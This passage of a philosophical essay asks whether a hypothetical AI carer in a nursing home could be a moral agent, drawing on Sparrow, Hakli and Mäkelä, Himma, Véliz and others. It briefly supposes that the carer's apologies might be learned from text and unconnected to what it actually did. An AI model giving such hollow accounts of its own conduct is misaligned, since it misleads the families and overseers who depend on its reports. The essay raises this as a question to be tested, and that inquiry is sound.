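In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) draws on the philosopher Raimond Gaita and imagines a man called Adam, whose father is in a coma. If the doctors stop treatment, the father will probably die, but his organs could save three people. Adam asks an app trained on ethics journals, does what it says and sleeps soundly. Most of us would think him shallow, but we wouldn't think that of a man who used an app to work out the interest on his mortgage. Anybody could do that sum for the man, but Adam's decision remains his own whoever advises him, and any remorse he later feels will be about what he did.

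Sparrow adds that the value of moral advice depends on who gives it. A remark that is profound from someone who has lived through a similar loss may be banal on a tea towel. He thinks machines can't stand behind their words as people do, because they have no life that could show they understand what is at stake, and no face or body that could express that understanding. He would give the carer's statement that it couldn't risk Edith falling no more weight than a remark printed on a tea towel.

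But moral authority is different from moral agency. A glib nineteen-year-old who has never lost anyone has little authority on death, and Adam would be unwise to ask her about his father. We would still blame her, though, if she worked at the home and left Edith lying on the floor. A lack of authority is a good reason not to ask a machine for moral guidance, but it doesn't show that the machine can't act morally.

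Sparrow's argument about remorse is stronger. He thinks a moral decision has to be a decision *for* the one who makes it, so it must at least make sense to imagine the agent feeling remorse. A carer that forgot Edith every morning couldn't regret anything it had done to her. But suppose the carer could remember its years at the home, and had once failed to prevent a fall in a corridor. If it told the family without being asked, and checked that corridor every night afterwards, it would show much of what we look for in a remorseful person. This wouldn't settle whether it felt anything, which is the question about consciousness again.

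Sparrow thinks nothing a machine said could remove doubt about whether its remorse was real. We seldom have this doubt about people, because we see their distress in their faces. We have more reason to doubt the carer, since it could have learned its apologies from text. But researchers can examine the carer in a way that nobody can examine Adam. An experiment like Gurnee and colleagues', which used planted thoughts, might reveal that an apology had no connection with what the carer remembered doing, though it couldn't show that the carer was suffering.

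### A past of one's own

A carer might have every ability a moral agent needs and still not be one because of where its values came from. The philosophers Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argued this in 2019, using Alfred Mele's account of autonomy. In one of Mele's stories, Ann is a hard-working philosopher who has come to value her work above almost everything else. Her colleague Beth has other interests. Their dean wants Beth to be more productive, so he has her brainwashed overnight to give her Ann's values. Beth is now as devoted to philosophy as Ann, but her devotion doesn't seem to be her own. Hakli and Mäkelä argue that a robot similarly lacks autonomy because other people engineered its values.

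One reply is that children don't choose their upbringing either, yet a woman whose parents raised her to be kind deserves credit for her kindness. Defenders of the historical view can answer that parents can't just install values, because a child argues, tests what she has learned against experience, and drops some of it as she grows up. This does distinguish upbringing from brainwashing, but the difference lies in what happens after the child has acquired the values. If the carer could question its training in the light of what it learned from the residents, and sometimes change its mind, it would have much of what the growing child has.

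Beth's case is also disturbing because the dean overrode values she already had. A new machine has no earlier values to override, so its first training is more like a childhood than like what happened to Beth. Later training may be different. If the carer had come to respect the residents' wishes over several years, and the company then retrained it in a weekend to put costs first, its case would be very much like Beth's.

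A machine cannot change its past by becoming more intelligent. If engineers made an exact copy of the carer this morning, the copy would have the same abilities and would seem to remember protecting Edith, but it would never have met her. On a strictly historical view of responsibility, the original might be responsible for its future conduct while the copy was not, even though both would do the same things for the same reasons. Many philosophers find this hard to believe and think responsibility depends on what an agent is like now.

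### Whether blame would have a point

Some parts of holding the carer responsible would suit a machine better than others. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that because military robots will sometimes make mistakes, engineers should build them to respond properly to blame. If Edith had been hurt, her daughter might demand an explanation. The carer could give one, accept or dispute the charge, and change how it works. But people also blame wrongdoers to make them feel bad, which would be pointless if the carer felt nothing. Semler makes a similar point about praise meant to make an agent happy.

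Behdadi and Munthe think philosophers focus too much on defining moral agency, and should instead ask how far to include machines in practices like these. Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, assumes that language models are not moral agents and proposes ten criteria for judging their behaviour, including sensitivity to context and openness to correction. Such criteria may be all a nursing home needs to decide whether to let the carer work nights. Its managers would still have to decide who is responsible for an accident. They can't leave the blame with the carer if it is not a moral agent, and even if it is one, they are still responsible for having put it in charge of the tablets, as they would be with a human carer.

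### What learning could supply

| Proposed condition | Does the carer meet it? | Could learning supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Interactivity, autonomy and adaptability (Floridi and Sanders) | Yes, but so does the heating | Largely, but this is too little for responsibility |
| Consciousness (Himma) | Unknown | Not as far as anyone knows |
| Sentience (Véliz) | Unknown | Not as far as anyone knows |
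| Acting for moral reasons (Purves and colleagues) | Yes, if what guides it counts as beliefs and desires | Yes, on the same assumption |
| Action, concepts, responsiveness and understanding (Semler) | Apparently | Yes |
| Commitments that mean something to it (Keshet) | Only if it remembers its decisions and answers for them | Yes for answering for them; disputed for meaning |
| Moral authority and remorse (Sparrow) | Little authority; perhaps the outward part of remorse | In part, through a long life among people |
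| Values with the right history (Hakli and Mäkelä) | It depends on how its makers trained and retrained it | No, though it could learn to revise its values |

Most of the conditions that a machine could meet by learning are abilities, such as using moral concepts or answering for a past decision. A machine with human-level intelligence would by definition have the cognitive abilities, or at least be able to learn them. Other conditions, such as being conscious, feeling pain or having a certain past, concern what a machine is or how it came about. Human-level intelligence guarantees these only if it is impossible without them.

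Himma's view implies that human-level intelligence is impossible without consciousness. If deliberation and understanding require consciousness, anything with all of an adult's cognitive abilities must be conscious, so a human-level AI would automatically meet his condition for moral agency. The difficulty would be building one. The carer might pass every test but only seem to deliberate, in which case it would not have human-level intelligence.

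If Semler is right that deliberation doesn't require consciousness, a human-level AI might have no conscious experience. It could still be a moral agent on her account, but not on Véliz's. Even an AI that met Himma's standard might not meet Véliz's, because Véliz allows that something could conceivably be conscious without feeling pleasure or pain. A carer like that might be fully aware that Edith had fallen but be unable to mind.
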